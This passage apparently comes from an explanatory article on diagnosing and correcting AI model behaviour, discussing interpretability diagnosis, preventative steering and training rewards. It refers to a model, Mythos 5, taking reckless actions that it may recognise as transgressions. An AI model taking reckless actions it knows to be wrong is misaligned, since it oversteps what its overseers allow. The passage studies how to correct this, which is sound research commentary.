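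All of this is diagnosis, which can inform a decision about release but doesn't change the model. Anthropic has also published correction methods, including preventative steering, but its experiments with open models don't establish whether it uses the method to train Claude. A diagnosis can still narrow the choice of correction. If Mythos 5 does represent its reckless actions as transgressions, then it already recognises them, and changing what its training rewards would probably help more than adding examples of what counts as reckless.
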